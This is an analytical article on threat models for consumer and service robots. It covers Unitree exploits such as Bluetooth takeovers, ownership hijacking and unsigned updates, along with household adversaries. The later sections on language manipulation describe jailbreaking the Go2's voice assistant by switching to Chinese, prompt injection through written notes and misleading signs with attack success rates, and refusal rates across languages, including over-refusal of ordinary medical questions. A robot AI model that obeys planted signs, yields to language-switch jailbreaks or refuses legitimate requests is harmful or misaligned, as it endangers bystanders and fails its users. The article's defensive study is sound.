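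The researchers call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which goes further than their evidence. The reports they decoded contain data about the machine, but no pictures or sound from the room. The robot's microphones, cameras and lidar produce data streams inside it, but the researchers acknowledge they could not confirm that it sent these to the servers. Their capture lasted ten minutes, enough time for two or three reports.

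Their figures are also inconsistent. Sending a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes takes an average of little more than 100 bits per second, yet they measured about a million bits per second going to one of the servers. They do not explain the difference. It might be video, some harmless kind of traffic or a measuring error, and only a longer and more complete capture could show which. The lead researcher works for Alias Robotics, so an independent repeat would be especially useful.

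A maker has ordinary reasons to collect battery and joint readings, such as predicting motor failure, but a threat model should also consider what else the maker could do with the same access. A company that can update a robot remotely could later make it send video, and encryption would hide the pictures from an owner monitoring the network. Protection against the maker has to come from limits that an update cannot remove, or from a robot that works without the cloud. Tom's Hardware reports that the recent cloud failures have increased interest in vacuums that keep their maps and pictures offline.

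### How typical the flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community's database gives some indication of whether these cases are unusual. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group launched it on 2 December 2026, with data up to 16 November. The first analysis gives these figures:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby (robots, drones and AI software) | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
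| Attackable over a network without a login or any action by the user (robots only) | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix (robots only) | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 records describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

The database counts flaws, not robots, so a widely studied robot can contribute dozens of records. Researchers may also prefer to look for remotely exploitable flaws, because those attract more attention. The 65.5% figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers, or how many robots have been attacked. The database also has a commercial connection. VicOne helped to build it, and CTFtime lists researchers from the company's LAB R7 as organisers of the associated Robotic Hacking Village.

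Flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in make up a large share of those researchers have found. A designer who dismisses them as exotic would leave the most common kind of published robot flaw out of the threat model.

A network flaw, however, is not necessarily exploitable from anywhere on the internet. The usual severity scoring can count a flaw as a network flaw even if the robot normally sits behind a firewall (equipment or software that blocks unwanted connections), and some makers rely on that firewall.

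### Network security as the operator's job

Universal Robots makes arms that work beside people in factories. Its advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published in May, describes a flaw that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who could reach one of the arm's network services could run commands on its computer without logging in. The company issued a fix and urged customers to install it. It also told them that the attack works only if the service is switched on, that "security of your network is essential to security of your robot," and that its robots are not designed for direct access from the internet.

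There is a good case for this division of work. An attacker can't exploit a robot they can't reach, so a firewall protects against undiscovered flaws as well as known ones, and it protects old machines that no longer receive updates. A factory's staff, unlike the arm's maker, know which computers need to communicate with the arm. Universal Robots advises customers to separate the arms from the office network, turn off the service if they don't need it and otherwise restrict it to trusted computers. CISA knew of no attack using the flaw, but GCVE (2026) records its assessment that attackers could automate one and that it would give them total control.

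But a factory network can also fail to keep attackers out. TechRadar notes that an infected workstation on the same network could reach a robot arm. In 2017, Fortune reported that IOActive had remotely disabled important safety features on Universal Robots' arms. Experts can also lose track of what they have connected. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), robotics researchers searched the internet for exposed robots and found two of their own, a Baxter robot and a drone, that they had not meant to make public. Both could have hurt someone.

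Most households have nobody to do the operator's job. Their routers usually block uninvited connections from the internet, which provides part of the protection a factory gets from its firewall. Modern Robotics & A.I. recommends putting smart gadgets on a separate Wi-Fi network, which can keep an infected laptop from reaching the robot. Neither measure would have stopped someone from abusing the Shark, Romo or Neomow flaws, because these robots open their own connections to the maker's cloud and the router lets commands come back through them.

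In public spaces, the operator is often a company that can hire network engineers and send its robots' traffic through an encrypted private link, so it can reasonably take on more of the security work than a family can. But it doesn't run the mobile network or control who is within radio range, and a hotel's reception robot may have to share the building's Wi-Fi with guests.

Universal Robots' advice therefore makes sense as an extra layer of protection for customers with network staff. A home robot should withstand a hostile device on the family's Wi-Fi without help from such staff. Its maker also has to ensure that nobody can use one robot's credentials to control another, because neither a household nor a delivery company can fix that on the maker's servers.

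## Untrusted devices near the robot

A command can reach a robot unread and unaltered over a properly encrypted link and still be one the robot should not follow. Suppose a game on the owner's phone sends a robot dog a command to walk forward, and the companion app passes it on. The owner didn't ask the robot to move, but better encryption would not help because the problem is the device that sent the command.

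Huang and colleagues ask designers to assume "untrusted local devices". A workable reading is that a device gets no authority merely from being close enough to connect to the robot directly. Refusing every nearby device would make the robot useless to its owner, so the robot has to establish which device is sending a command, who is using it and whether that person may give that particular command.

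Unitree's set-up process treats whoever completes the Bluetooth exchange as the owner. The buyer is usually the person standing next to a new robot, but Bluetooth passes through walls, so neighbours in a block of flats may also be in range.

### Phones, controllers, accessories and cables

The owner's phone is the device a robot has most reason to trust, but it runs dozens of apps that the robot's maker has never seen. The seventh flaw in the Go2 audit is in a relay, a small service inside Unitree's app that carries movement commands and status requests to the robot. Unitree meant only its own app to use the relay, but Huang and colleagues found that any other app on the phone could send it commands, which it forwarded without checking where they came from. The robot didn't check either, because its commands follow a predictable format and carry no proof of who issued them. An attacker would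 first have to get a malicious app onto the owner's phone, which is an obstacle, though a smaller one than breaking encryption.

In February 2026 Laflamme and his colleague described another way in through the phone. Go2 owners can build small programs in the app and start them with a button on the robot's hand-held controller. According to *CVE-2026-27510* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the robot ran these programs with root access and didn't check whether anyone had altered them. Anyone with access to the phone's storage could change one. Owners could also share programs through a marketplace in the app, so a remote attacker could use a malicious program to compromise the robot of anyone who imported and ran it.

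A visitor's phone has the same kind of radio as the owner's, so the robot or its cloud service needs some way to tell the two apart. The Go2's eighth flaw is that Unitree's service accepts the first person who claims a robot as its owner, an approach engineers call trust on first use. A new robot has no owner to consult, so the approach makes some sense. It works tolerably if the first claimant really is the buyer and the robot can prove its identity, but the Go2 has no secret of its own to prove it with. A stranger could therefore claim a new robot before the buyer finishes setting it up, or claim one that somebody has just reset. Huang and colleagues add that someone who was briefly within Bluetooth range could collect the necessary details and register the robot later from anywhere.

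The ninth flaw lets a stranger cancel the owner's registration remotely. Unitree's service requires a login token from the app but no proof from the robot, so an intruder can cancel the registration after compromising the app or copying an earlier cancellation request. The robot then counts as unclaimed, and the intruder can claim it. If the owner gets it back, the intruder can repeat the process.

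NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* records that the Go2 did not check who was sending messages on one channel of its internal messaging system, or message bus. Somebody on the local network could plant a program and assign it to a button on the hand-held controller. The program ran with root access when the operator pressed that button, and the assignment survived a restart. Checking only the operator, the controller and the button signal would not reveal this attack, because the operator and controller are genuine and the signal reaches the robot intact.

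The entry covers versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 of the Go2's software, and version 1.1.11 of the EDU edition for teaching and development. Unitree had closed the channel in version 1.1.11 of the ordinary edition, but Laflamme and his colleague found the flaw in the phone programs the same day. He reports that Unitree issued a fix for that second flaw in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and began vetting marketplace programs more strictly. The bus flaw will probably stay in the EDU edition, because its buyers want to send the robot their own commands and a bus that accepts commands from any program makes this easy.

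An accessory, such as an extra camera or a gripper, may connect to the robot's internal network. If the components on that network trust one another, they will also trust the accessory and whoever wrote its software. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a comparable weakness in the G1 humanoid, where someone who could reach its internal services over a network cable could get root access without logging in. None of the researchers cited here reports testing a malicious accessory, so the danger is inferred from how the robots are built.

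Huang and colleagues found a flaw at the Go2's expansion interfaces, the tenth on their list. Anyone who plugs a laptop into a USB port on the main computer can copy all the software and data stored there, including passwords and encryption keys, and write altered software back. The Go2 does not check at startup that its software is genuine, so the altered software would survive any fix to the app or the cloud service, and the owner would have no reliable way to notice it.

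Unitree's official updates are not much better protected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an outsider can obtain the key material behind them, alter an update and have the robot accept it as genuine. This appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, although nobody had published a way to get such an update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge.

An attacker with a cable has to reach each robot in person, which rules out the mass takeovers possible through a shared cloud. In a private home, mostly family, guests and repairers can do this. Almost anyone can reach a delivery robot waiting on a pavement or a reception robot left in a hotel lobby overnight, so the designers of these robots have more reason to worry about exposed ports.

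### Two Bluetooth takeovers

A nearby robot is also a local device, and it can carry an attack to places the attacker never goes. Two sets of findings about Unitree robots raised this possibility: UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published on 20 September 2025, and UniBLEed, which Laflamme published on 27 August 2026.

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | G1 EDU humanoid |
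| Software versions | Go2 and B2 up to 1.1.8, G1 and H1 up to 1.4.4 | 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 |
| Access gained | Root | Root on the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker |
| Severity out of 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 over Bluetooth, 8.8 over the local network |
| Spread between robots | Claimed, with no test reported | Tested on two robots in one room |

UniPwn exploited the shared key and the unchanging introduction message that Huang and colleagues later listed among their ten flaws. These let a stranger's device pass for the app. The robot then accepted Wi-Fi details from the device and ran any commands hidden in them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), robots with such different bodies had the same flaw because Unitree built the software of all four from one original code base.

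IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes the two researchers as saying that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and "automatically compromise them". The example they published only made a robot restart, but Makris warned that a real attacker could install software that stole data and blocked the maker's updates. He was particularly concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and said the force ignored his attempts to contact it.

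It is unclear how far Unitree has fixed UniPwn. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would deliver them soon, but IEEE Spectrum quotes no list of flaws or version numbers. There is some indirect evidence that newer software is safe. INCIBE lists no affected version after 1.1.8 for the dogs or 1.4.4 for the humanoids, and Laflamme put version 1.1.7 on his own Go2 because UniPwn still worked on that version.

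By the time of UniBLEed, the G1 EDU's Bluetooth set-up relied on a key unique to each robot. This was an improvement, but as described earlier, anyone with an account could get that key from Unitree's cloud. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) says the attacker needs no credentials, whereas the attack Laflamme demonstrated depended on getting the key from the cloud. His research took about three months, and according to Xakep, he reproduced the flaws on four robots. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a second route, which starts from the local network and does not need Bluetooth.

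Paganini writes that the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but both official records list only the EDU edition. The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in the ordinary G1. The possible harm is more serious than with a vacuum. Laflamme writes that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg).

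The cloud's new ownership check is the only UniBLEed fix with some independent confirmation. Laflamme says it stops the exact attack he demonstrated, so an attacker without an old key would now need an account registered to the target robot. The September robot software, which Modern Robotics & A.I. identifies as version 1.5.5.0, has no such confirmation.

His test showed that one G1 could take over another, but not that the second could then take over a third, or that the attack would work between buildings. In a similar demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, security researchers from the group DARKNAVY took over a humanoid by speaking to it, then used its short-range radio to attack a second robot. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the second robot was offline, and Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some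 Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that it was taken over within minutes. Again, only one robot attacked one other, but the demonstration showed that disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't protect it from a hijacked robot nearby.

CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the announcement of a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, advertises takeovers of Unitree humanoids through local Wi-Fi and LoRa as well as Bluetooth. LoRa is a low-power radio that usually carries much further than Bluetooth, so a "local" attacker may be some way down the street.

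An infection keeps growing only if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other robot before somebody repairs it. Few homes have a second Unitree robot within Bluetooth range, so an outbreak among households seems unlikely for now. An outbreak seems more likely in a laboratory, at a trade fair or in a hire company's storeroom, where there may be dozens of identical machines. A designer should assume that a neighbouring robot of the same model may be compromised, even though nobody has yet shown a long chain of infections.

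### Who counts as an adversary

So far the attackers have been strangers, and the owner has been easy to identify. Households are often less tidy.

If a couple share one account for a robot dog, one of them can use its camera from work to watch the other without the other's consent. The phone is genuine, the password is correct and the account belongs to the household, so every check described above would succeed. Fixing UniBLEed's cloud flaw doesn't help much either, since a partner may already have the registered account that the remaining attack requires.

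The person watching has permission to use the robot, but not to spy with it. A threat model that divides people into owners and intruders misses this person. Separate accounts would at least show who had used the camera, and someone who moves out could lose access without everyone else needing a new password. But they don't settle who may remove whom. If either partner can remove the other, an abusive partner can do so first. If only the person who set up the robot can remove accounts, the other partner has no way to end that person's access.

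The maker cannot know which of them is in the right, but it can make secret watching difficult for everyone, including the registered owner. It can give the robot a camera cover and a light or sound that the app cannot turn off while someone is watching remotely. A burglar would notice the light too, but that drawback seems acceptable for a robot in a family home. These measures would not stop a determined partner with technical skill and hours alone with the robot, and a designer could reasonably list that person among the threat model's exclusions.

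Either the seller or the buyer of a second-hand robot may be the adversary. A seller may keep a login or a copied key, or leave a hidden program in the robot, and so be able to watch the new owner's home. On an affected Go2, a program that the seller had assigned to a controller button would survive a restart. The buyer may recover the seller's Wi-Fi password from the robot's storage. A factory reset ought to protect both, but resetting a Go2 makes it available to whoever claims it first.

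A safer transfer would erase the household's data, end every earlier login and give the robot new keys before the buyer sets it up. Deciding who may start the transfer is harder. If the seller has to approve it, a thief can't register a stolen robot, but neither can someone who buys one from a dead person's estate or from a company that has closed. If possession is enough, honest buyers and thieves can both register the robot. For a cheap vacuum, requiring only possession is probably better. The owner of a $20,000 humanoid, Paganini's figure for the G1 EDU, has more reason to want protection against theft, so requiring the seller's approval may be better if the maker has some way of dealing with a seller who can't be reached.

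A bystander has no account but should still be able to stop the robot. Someone whose foot is under a delivery robot cannot be expected to prove who they are first. Designers can allow this by requiring authorisation only for commands that increase the danger. Anyone may then stop the robot, but only an authorised person may restart it, preferably only while standing next to it. The Yarbo mower lacked this restriction on restarting, so an attacker could re-arm it after someone had pressed the emergency stop.

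Pranksters and burglars can stop the robot too, and how much that matters depends on how they do it. To use a button on the robot's body, a person has to come within arm's reach, and can stop only that robot. A stop command sent by radio without a login, as on the Vision 60, is easier to abuse, because someone out of sight could halt the robot in the middle of a road. Stopping can also cause harm by itself. A humanoid that immediately cuts power to its motors may fall on the person who pressed the button, so it may have to sit or kneel first.

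### Locks that keep out owners

Huang and colleagues consider protecting the robot's built-in software the most important remedy. They want the robot to start only with approved software, block a return to older versions and close its service port to people without permission. But those people may include the robot's owner, independent repairers and security researchers.

The Go2's history supports the objection. Laflamme and his colleague received their robot on 24 October 2025 and found the message-bus flaw two days later. They started with tools from RoboVerse, a community that studies and modifies Unitree robots, and used them to install older software that was still vulnerable to UniPwn. A ban on installing older versions would have blocked that route. It would also have stopped a thief or a dishonest repairer from reintroducing the same weakness in someone else's robot.

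Owners may need access to their robot's software to protect themselves. In September 2025, when fixes for UniPwn were not yet available, researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep their Unitree robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. If the maker locks the robot and then stops responding or goes out of business, the owner can only wait or switch the robot off. A repairer who cannot load software onto a replacement circuit board may not be able to finish the repair.

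Makers can invite researchers to report vulnerabilities, as Unitree did when it opened a reporting programme in November 2025. Laflamme found its security team prompt and professional and, according to Paganini, received $5,000 for the two main UniBLEed findings. This is much better than the silence that met UniPwn, but the programme depends on the company's continued goodwill and gives owners and repairers no access.

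Makers can also sell an open edition for laboratories and a locked one for homes, as Unitree partly does with its EDU robots. But the bus flaw will probably remain in the open edition, and students, cleaners and visitors share rooms with these robots without having chosen to be near an experimental machine.

Huang and colleagues ask for auditable software, which would let outsiders inspect what the robot runs even if they could not change it. Inspection would help researchers and cautious buyers, but it would not let owners remove a service they consider unsafe.

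Letting the owner open the lock would address more of the objection. The maker would deliver the robot locked, and the owner could unlock it through a deliberate action at the robot itself. Unlocking would erase the stored data and leave a permanent warning that anyone in the household could see. Some Android phones already work roughly this way. The warning matters most to a second-hand buyer and to a partner who did not unlock the robot.

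Even then, the limits on force and speed should probably stay locked. An owner who replaces a vacuum's navigation software mainly risks a badly cleaned floor, but removing the limits from a humanoid also endangers visitors who don't know about the change. There is a good case for keeping everything locked on a robot that works in public, because strangers can reach its ports and the company operating it can negotiate repair access before buying.

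## Manipulation through language, in any language

A robot that acts on requests can do harm if someone words a request the right way, even when every key is secret and every connected phone is genuine. Huang and colleagues call this "multi-language manipulation", a term that covers at least three different problems.

Suppose a household humanoid should not carry boiling water. It refuses a teenager who asks in English but agrees when he asks in Welsh, because its safeguards handle Welsh less well. The next day it reads a note on the kitchen table telling it to unlock the back door, and it does so. Then a delivery driver asks it, politely and in plain English, to let him in.

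More safety training in Welsh would probably stop the teenager. It might not help with the note, which is a prompt injection, because the robot has to recognize that the note is not an instruction from its owner. It would not stop the driver, because his request contains no trick and nothing harmful. The robot should obey the same words from the owner, but the driver has no authority to give the order.

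### The Go2's answers in Chinese

The sixth flaw in the Go2 audit is the same kind of problem as the teenager case. The voice assistant refused improper requests in English, but Huang and colleagues got it to go along with role-playing, insults and other unsafe conversation in Chinese.

The audit doesn't say how many requests the testers tried or name the language model, and its example conversations compare only two languages. Huang and colleagues write that an attacker could also get past the safeguards by changing dialect or phrasing, but they present evidence only for switching from English to Chinese. The examples show that the assistant can fail in this way, but a model may answer the same question differently on another day, so a handful of conversations could exaggerate the difference between the languages.

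This failure is also surprising in Chinese. Safeguards tend to be weakest in languages with little training text, but Chinese has plenty and is the language of the robot's maker. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two languages pass through different filters or backup models, some of which lack full safety training. They did not confirm this, but if they are right, the fault is in how Unitree assembled the assistant, and another maker could have the same problem in a language that its model handles well.

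### From words to movement

A robot dog that insults a child is unpleasant but causes no physical injury. Huang and colleagues argue that a jailbreak could also lead to unsafe motion, because conversation often controls a robot's modes, tasks and movements. They report no test in which a conversation made the Go2 move.

Unsafe speech can lead to unsafe movement only if the assistant can issue movement commands. Many voice assistants can only talk, so jailbreaking one produces only speech. If the assistant can issue movement commands, the model must also express the dangerous action in the structured form that the planner accepts, not just agree to it in conversation. The action must then pass the planner and any safety controller. Huang and colleagues recommend separating conversation from actuation, which would stop this process early, but complete separation would also prevent the robot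 from fetching a cup when its owner asks for one.

Researchers have completed this chain on other robots. In 2024 several groups used carefully worded requests to jailbreak robots controlled by language models. Huang and colleagues cite later work which found that altered images and misleading surroundings could also fool the models that control robots. That work also proposed defences, though Huang and colleagues consider reliable ones still very hard to achieve.

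Words affect movement most directly in a vision-language-action model, which turns what the robot sees and reads into movements. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes a stage demonstration in Taiwan by VicOne, whose researchers had trained a robot dog to take up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. When they laid a flyer with aggressive wording over part of the woman's picture, the dog threw punches.

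VicOne sells robot security and trained the model itself, so the demonstration is not evidence about any product on sale. The dog had also already learned to fight, and the flyer changed only when it fought. But the demonstration does show printed words changing a robot's physical actions, which the Go2 audit does not.

### Refusals by language in current models

The first studies, in 2023, found that people could often get a harmful answer by translating the request into a language with little training text. Models have changed a great deal since then, and newer results are more mixed.

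The broadest comparison comes from government bodies in Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, most of them AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. People who knew each language judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but always stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results.

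Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other. Most of these results come from a single run, and the report does not show which model was which.

Its automated judge disagreed with the human judges most often when a model gave a warning and then provided harmful help anyway, which the automated judge tended to count as acceptable. This matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. A robot that warns its owner about hot water and then carries the pan across the room has not refused, so a test of a robot has to record what it does as well as what it says.

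Most such tests translate the whole request, but people in bilingual homes often switch languages mid-sentence. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested similar mixed-language requests using English, Chinese and Spanish. They kept the frame of each sentence in English, translated either the words that ask for something or the words that describe the harmful content, and compared how often a model refused the two versions.

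For Mistral Small 4, changing which part was in Spanish changed the refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4-mini, none of the differences exceeded two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek fell in between, with three of their four differences at about five points, but with this many comparisons those could be due to chance. Software assembled the sentences from machine translations, so they were clumsier than real speech, and another language model decided which answers counted as refusals. The Mistral result also came from an exploratory part of the study. A maker would still be unwise to conclude from separate tests in English and Spanish that a robot is safe for a family that mixes the two.

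Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model avoided helping with 96.34% of them when tested through the API with no system prompt, and 98.54% when tested on Anthropic's consumer site, which adds one. A robot maker would use the API and write its own system prompt, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for robots.

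These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they combine all seven languages, so they could hide a weak result in one. If each language had the same number of requests, six languages at 98.4% and one at 84% would produce the same 96.34%. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, compares the same seven languages. *Section 8* describes the differences between them as minimal. The seven don't include any language with few speakers.

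Results are still weaker for languages with less training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a 2026 paper, found that models refused fewer harmful requests as a language's resources declined. Yet the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even in several cases where they seldom refused. The paper's explanation is that this distinction apparently failed to trigger a refusal.

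According to *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the gap between languages is greatest in models built around lower-resource languages, such as Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. A company selling home robots in India might choose such a model because the model understands its customers better, and run into the gap as a result.

### Misleading signs

The note on the kitchen table works differently, because its author never speaks to the robot. The most detailed test of this idea, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The researchers placed misleading signs where the cameras of drones and vehicles would see them. They tested two models that understand both pictures and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model that can run on a robot's own computer.

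The tasks were choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from the air and deciding how a car should drive. The drone pictures came from simulators and the driving pictures from real streets. The researchers also printed signs and tried them on a small robot car in a university building, with a second vehicle blocking its way. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

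| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, misleading sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, misleading sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone choosing a roof | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

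The first three rows use pictures that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. The columns without a sign matter because InternVL2.5 sometimes made the dangerous choice anyway. In the driving test, it did so a third of the time without a sign and about half the time with one. GPT-4o hardly ever made the dangerous choice unless it saw a sign.

In another simulation, the drone flew the whole approach instead of judging single pictures. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

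In one trial with the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but its decision was still to proceed because of the sign. Better perception would not have prevented this, since the model had already recognised the danger.

An attacker would need some preparation. Plain signs often failed, and the researchers used software to search for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene. They also assumed the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions. None of the machines was a home robot, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the attacker doesn't have to touch the robot or join its network, and could remove the sign afterwards.

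Burbano and colleagues also made signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Each made the driving system turn left when people were crossing. They give one example of each and no success rates, so their claim that the attack works across languages is weak in much the same way as the Go2 finding. Their purpose in translating differed from that of the Go2's testers, who changed language to get past the safeguards. A sign in another language may be no more effective against the model, but bystanders who cannot read it are less likely to take it down.

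A maker could tell the robot to ignore all writing, but that would make it much less useful, and it would miss a wet-floor notice or a worker's sign directing traffic. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the group plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions and check that they fit the robot's task. Authentication may suit a warehouse that prints its own signs, but a household is unlikely to add a digital signature to a shopping list.

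### Who may give the order

Authentication and authorisation are separate for spoken commands, just as they are in a cloud service. A robot that recognises the voice of the owner's eight-year-old daughter still needs a rule about whether she may ask it to fetch the scissors. For some commands, the robot doesn't need to know who is speaking, since anybody should be able to tell it to stop.

Burbano and colleagues think that checking who gives an instruction can work where the trusted people form a closed group, such as the members of a household with a smart speaker. They argue that it fails on a public street, where a robot may need to listen to strangers. Their argument about streets is convincing, but households are a little less closed than they suggest, because they also contain visitors, carers, babysitters and televisions. A recording of the owner might fool voice recognition, and a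 registered person can still give an order they should not, as the couple with the shared robot dog showed.

It is better to tie permission to both the person and the action. An owner might let a carer send the robot to fetch medicine but not view the camera recordings. Voice recognition is weak evidence of identity for an order that could injure someone or open the house, so the robot could ask for confirmation on a registered phone.

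#### A multilingual household

A family might include a grandmother who speaks Cantonese, parents who speak Cantonese and English, and a daughter who mixes the two. A nervous maker might restrict their robot to English because it has tested English most thoroughly, but this would shut out the grandmother, who may have the most use for a robot that fetches things.

In the joint government test, the Canadian team found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers. This is somewhat reassuring, though the team tested only privacy and intellectual property. Misunderstanding seems a more ordinary danger. The models sometimes confused Cantonese with similar languages, and the translation software often produced Mandarin instead of Cantonese. A robot that misunderstands which object or room is meant can cause an accident even if no one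 is trying to manipulate it.

The most likely manipulator in this home is the daughter. If she asks the robot in English to carry a pan of soup and it refuses, she will probably try Cantonese, and then a mixture of the two. A safeguard that depends on how the model reacts to each sentence gives her many attempts. If the robot has a fixed rule that children can't order it to carry hot things, she gains nothing by changing language, as long as the robot recognizes her as a child and the soup as hot. Checks on the planned action, whatever the language of the request, can catch some of the cases where it gets either wrong.

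The grandmother also has to be able to stop the robot. It should recognise the word for "stop" in every language the household uses, but speech recognition may fail when someone is frightened or the television is on, so she needs a stop button as well.

#### A tourist at a station

A woman from Kenya asks a station robot in Swahili how to reach her platform. The robot can't tell who she is, but it doesn't need to, because it can give directions, read out the timetable and call a member of staff for anyone. It can't open a staff gate for a stranger, whatever language they use. With these limits, if a stranger jailbreaks the robot, the worst it can do is say something offensive or false.

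A designer could misread the assumption as a reason to distrust unfamiliar languages, and the tourist would suffer for it. *HealMed* (2026) gives some idea of how often models refuse legitimate questions. It put ordinary medical questions to four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused only 0.44% overall, or about 16 questions, but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili (a rate of 1.5%) and Zulu (2%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two questions in 3,600.

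Refusals of this kind are therefore rare and may be disappearing. A wrong answer is probably the greater risk to the tourist. Vij and colleagues report more invented or meaningless responses in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in languages with more training text. A robot that confidently sends her to the wrong platform does more harm than one that fetches a human. The robot could show the platform number and a map on its screen so she can check its answer against the station's signs.

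A robot in a station has to read signs, or it won't notice that a lift is out of order. A reasonable rule is to let writing make the robot more careful but never less careful. A sign could then make it stop or take another route, but not drive on when its sensors detect a person. Pranksters could still send it on detours with false notices, and the station's staff would have to tolerate some of that.

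### Whether better models will close the gap

Some people will reply that this weakness is temporary because models are becoming safer in every language. They will argue that designing a robot around last year's failures wastes money and makes the robot less helpful.

There is good evidence for part of this. GPT-5.4-mini treated the mixed sentences almost identically, and refusals of innocent medical questions have nearly vanished in the newer models that *HealMed* tested. It is also encouraging that models register harm internally in languages where they fail to refuse it, because strengthening that signal restored refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes the more direct approach of using templates to produce safety training in many languages, and its tests include 16 languages that the training left out.

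But a robot may not run the best model. Its maker may choose a small one that works without the internet, or one that specialises in a regional language, and an owner may keep the robot for years after the maker stops updating it. Mistral Small 4, a recent model, still showed a large difference between languages. A model that treats languages equally can also comply with some harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 gave harmful help on about one in 27 of Anthropic's test requests. Those requests were for a chatbot, so the rate doesn't carry over to a robot, but someone who lives with a robot can try many times.

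More capable models could be easier to attack with signs. The signs transferred to new pictures better with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's superior reading. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A more capable model might also be better at judging when a sign makes no sense, but a designer can't count on that improvement arriving before the robot goes on sale.

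The objection is therefore strongest against the "in any language" part of the assumption. The gap between major languages may well become too small to matter in leading models, and a maker that uses one could reasonably spend less on it than the Go2 finding alone would suggest. But better language skills will not settle who has authority. A model that refused every harmful request in every language would still have no reason to turn away the delivery driver, because opening a door is an ordinary request. The robot can refuse him only if the owner has told it who may open the door, and if nobody can change that rule just by talking to it.

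## How this differs from threat models for household internet devices

Huang and colleagues say the traditional assumptions of mobile and IoT security "fail to hold" once a machine combines conversation, sensing, movement and cloud-based ownership, but they don't list these assumptions or show which ones fail. IoT, the internet of things, means everyday objects with a network connection, such as cameras, light bulbs and washing machines. Engineers have years of practice protecting such objects, and a robot vacuum is arguably one of them. If the existing threat model covers robots, robot makers should follow it instead of writing a new one.

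### The traditional model

No single document sets out this model in full, but guidance for device makers fairly consistently assumes a remote attacker who uses simple methods against many devices at once. ETSI, a European standards body, says it designed its consumer device standard to prevent "large-scale, prevalent attacks". The standard's introduction, which OVE's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) reprints for Austria, gives easily guessed passwords as an example of the weaknesses the standard addresses. The standard does not focus on sophisticated attacks or those that need sustained physical access.

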